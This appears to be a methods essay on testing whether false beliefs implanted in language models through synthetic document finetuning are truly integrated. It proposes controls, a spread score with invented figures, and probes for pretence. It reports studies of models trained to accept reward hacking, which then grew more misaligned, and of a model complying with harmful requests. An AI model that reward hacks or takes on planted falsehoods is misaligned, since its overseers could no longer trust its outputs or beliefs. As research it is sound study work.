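A model faced with an open contradiction may respond in one of four ways. It may give up the claim, deny the conflicting fact, invent a way for both to be true, or repeat both without connecting them. Only the last ignores the contradiction. A Llama 3.1 8B model, told in its prompt that Microsoft was founded in Seattle in 1978, had to account for records of an office in Albuquerque in 1975. It answered that the company had operated in Albuquerque early on but was not founded there. This answer protects the claim from evidence, but it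 also shows that the claim affects how the model interprets other facts. The vague appeals to nuance that Slocum and colleagues report are closer to ignoring the contradiction.

However, asking a model to reconcile two statements strongly prompts it to invent an explanation. A follow-up question can show whether the model uses that explanation. Suppose an edited model explains that recipes give 350°F because home ovens run 100 degrees hotter than their dials. Researchers could ask what a thermometer would show in a home oven set to 350°F. If the model answers 350°F instead of 450°F, it produced the explanation only because it was asked for one.

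### Withdrawing the claim

If a model inferred that ovens wear out faster because cakes bake at 450°F, it should drop that conclusion once it learns that cakes bake at 350°F. If it learned the claim about oven wear separately, it may keep that claim even after the temperature is corrected.

The false story about cakes provides a ready-made control, because it also says that professional bakers use frozen butter. That detail doesn't depend on the temperature. The test would have three steps:

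1. Implant the whole story, then record the model's answers about the temperature, oven wear and butter.
2. Train the model further on documents that correct the temperature and never mention wear or butter.
3. Ask all the questions again.

If the model had inferred the extra oven wear from the temperature, its estimate of wear should return to normal while its belief about frozen butter remains. If the butter belief disappears too, the second round of training has probably undone the whole false story. If the butter belief and the high wear estimate both remain, the model had stored the wear separately from the temperature.

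Removing the small matrices that SDF adds would not withdraw the claim alone, since it removes everything the documents taught. Correcting the model in conversation takes less compute than retraining it, but the result is harder to interpret because the model may accept 350°F as a premise for the rest of the conversation, as it might any figure a user supplied.

### Controls

Four controls are useful for nearly all of these tests.

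| Control | Example | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A true fact implanted by the same method | A surprising truth that the unaltered model gets wrong | SDF isolates whatever it teaches |
| A fact from ordinary training | Crusty bread bakes at about 450°F | Even real knowledge spreads no further |
| The same claim given only in the prompt | A system prompt about baking cakes at 450°F | The model is following a premise |
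| Unrelated statements | Chile is a country | Training has shifted all the answers |

Bread allows an unusually close comparison because the unedited model has already learned that it bakes at about 450°F. Researchers can ask that model about the fuel, wear and warm-up time of a bakery that makes only bread. If an edited model uses the cake claim fully, its answers for a cake bakery should move towards those figures. If neither the cake answers nor the bread answers reflect the heat, the cake claim is no more isolated than ordinary knowledge.

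The unrelated statements should include some on nearby subjects. After changing a model's answer to whether a viper is a vertebrate, Hase and colleagues check a statement that follows from it (a viper has a brain), one that is related but independent (a viper is venomous) and one unrelated to vipers (Chile is a country). For cakes, a nearby statement might be that sponge cakes contain eggs. Without such statements, researchers might mistake a general disruption of the model's knowledge of baking for the spread of the claim.

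The prompt control should use several wordings, because wording can make a large difference. Sutradhar and Roger measured how often their Qwen3-8B model, before reinforcement learning, accepted a claim without citing the prompt. The rate fell from 0.77 to about 0.4 when they rewrote single-sentence claims as news articles and policy documents.

### A spread score

A simple score could combine several of these controls. For any implanted claim, let

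r = average shift in its consequences / shift in the claim itself

Each shift is the probability that the edited model gives a statement minus the probability that the unaltered model gives it. Researchers first subtract the average shift in unrelated statements from both the top and the bottom. They calculate *r* for the false claim and for a true fact implanted in the same way, and then divide:

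spread score = r for the false claim / r for the true fact

A score of 1 means the falsehood spreads as far as a truth taught by the same method, and 0 means it doesn't spread at all. The following figures for the cake claim are invented.

| Invented figures | Cake claim | True fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, before and after | 0.05 → 0.89 | 0.10 → 0.92 |
| Held-out consequences, before and after | 0.30 → 0.46 | 0.30 → 0.62 |
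| Unrelated statements, before and after | 0.30 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.32 |
| Corrected shift in the claim | 0.84 − 0.04 = 0.80 | 0.82 − 0.02 = 0.80 |
| Corrected shift in the consequences | 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 | 0.32 − 0.02 = 0.30 |
| r | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The spread score is 0.15/0.375, or 0.40. The falsehood seems to have spread less than half as far as the truth.

That conclusion may be premature, because the cake claim may have weaker consequences. By the rule applied to the probe study, *r* should equal the strength of the link, which is how much the truth of the claim changes the probability of a consequence. Researchers could estimate the link by putting each version of the claim in the unaltered model's prompt and asking about the consequences. If the average link were 0.25 for the cake claim and 0.50 for the true fact, the cake claim's consequences would have moved 0.15/0.25, or 60 per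 cent, of the expected distance, and the true fact's 0.375/0.50, or 75 per cent. The adjusted score would be 0.60/0.75, or 0.80, so weak links would explain most of the apparent isolation.

The score is unreliable when the claim's own shift is small. The dwarf planet claim shifted by only 0.09 in the larger model of the probe study, so an error of 0.03 in the consequences would change *r* by 0.33.

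Probabilities near 0 or 1 also have little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues report their gaps in log-odds. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 in probability is a rise from 2.2 to 4.6 in log-odds. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 would give infinite log-odds, so they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, which turns 0 out of 20 into 1 out of 22. The rule about links holds only for probabilities, so it would be sensible to report the shifts on both scales.

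The score measures only how far consequences spread. A similar ratio could measure the response to counter-evidence, by dividing its effect on the false claim by the effect of equally strong counter-evidence on the true claim.

### Pretending to believe

An independent researcher who repeated some of Wang and colleagues' experiments argues that the field's core problem is its measures. The researcher trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey spoiling, and got results broadly similar to the original ones. The unaltered model then scored 100 per cent on all four main measures when a system prompt told it to pretend the claim was true. A model that is pretending presumably doesn't believe the claim, so these measures cannot distinguish belief from pretence.

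That these measures can fail to distinguish belief from pretence matters more when researchers use them to choose between methods of implanting claims, because a method that merely taught models to pretend would score very well. It matters less when researchers already know whether they have told a model to pretend.

The same researcher proposed a test in which pretending to believe the implanted claim would cause harm. The claim was that bleach is a good sports drink, and the questions made clear that the user was about to drink some undiluted. A model that was only pretending should stop. The results did not fit this expectation, but another researcher pointed out that the training seemed to have barely implanted the claim. That researcher suggested using a claim that is dangerous only in combination with something else. For example, a model that believed uranium was lighter than air might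 approve of jumping off a building on a uranium surfboard. This would also test whether the model can combine the claim with a second fact.

Harm scenarios are also an imperfect test, because the reasoning model R1 complied with harmful requests in a scenario it had described as fictional in its reasoning. But Slocum and colleagues' harm scenarios did separate pretending models from SDF models on some claims.

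Probes can provide another check alongside behavioural tests. Sturgeon and colleagues tried a more thorough form of character training that also trains the model on the character's reflections about itself. The resulting Llama models defended the character's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 70 per cent of the time, much like the misaligned model. But on a probe scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, those beliefs rose by only 0.12, compared with 0.28 for the falsehoods that rose most in the misaligned model. The probe can also be misleading, since its scores hardly changed for some falsehoods that the misaligned models expressed strongly.

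### Judges and missing answers

Most of these experiments use a language model as the judge, and its training data presumably included the fact that cakes bake at 350°F. It may therefore classify an answer that mentions neither temperature as normal, and so as true. Sutradhar and Roger give the judge both descriptions without saying which is real. This helps with obscure claims, but the judge can easily identify the false description of New York.

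Researchers can measure the judge's bias by mixing in answers from the unaltered model and counting how often the judge finds the falsehood in them. They can also avoid using a judge. Højmark and colleagues, for example, score simple features of model-written code, such as whether it contains more single than double quotation marks. A program could similarly read the temperature from code that controls an oven.

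Leaving out unclear answers can hide a difference between models. When Slocum and colleagues asked open questions about events after the knowledge cutoff, the unaltered model declined to answer about half the time and the finetuned model about a fifth of the time. If each model had given the false version in 80 per cent of its answers, both would score 80 per cent with refusals left out. But the unaltered model would have asserted the falsehood on 40 per cent of all questions, and the finetuned model on 64 per cent. Sutradhar and Roger divide by all the questions instead. Reporting the shares of false, true and unclear answers separately would let readers calculate the score either way.

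### Training on the test

A measure becomes less trustworthy once researchers train against it. After reinforcement learning trained Sutradhar and Roger's model not to cite its prompt, the model maintained claims more often when users challenged them, but it did slightly worse on questions that assumed the truth. If the training had deepened the belief, both results should have improved.

Researchers can also fit a method to a test without any such training. Slocum and colleagues developed their recipe on Llama 3 70B, which then showed the strongest belief of the models they compared. They say they cannot tell whether this model accepts implanted beliefs more easily or whether they had adapted the recipe to it. They also chose their system prompts by the score on one of their tests, which gave the prompted models an advantage on that test. Setting aside one kind of test until the method is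 final would be safer.

A test of what a model learns from later training would be a good candidate. Jose and Stastny used documents to train models to see reward hacking as acceptable, and the models expressed that belief in every kind of behavioural test used, including debate and practical tasks. But when later training taught them to reward hack, they became more misaligned than models that had never been trained on the documents. Their average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the models without the document training. Telling a model in its prompt during the later training that reward hacking was acceptable prevented most of the harm.

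The prompt was present at every step of that training, while the model had to recall the documents, so the comparison favours the prompt. Documents can also shape later learning. Models trained on documents that described reward hackers as judging moral questions by consequences began to judge them that way too after learning to reward hack.

Researchers could run a similar test for cakes by training the edited model on reviews that praise a new oven for holding a steady 450°F but don't mention what anyone baked in it. They would then ask the model which oven a cake shop should buy. If the implanted claim is integrated, the reviews should make the edited model more likely to recommend that oven, with a smaller effect on an unedited model trained on the same reviews.
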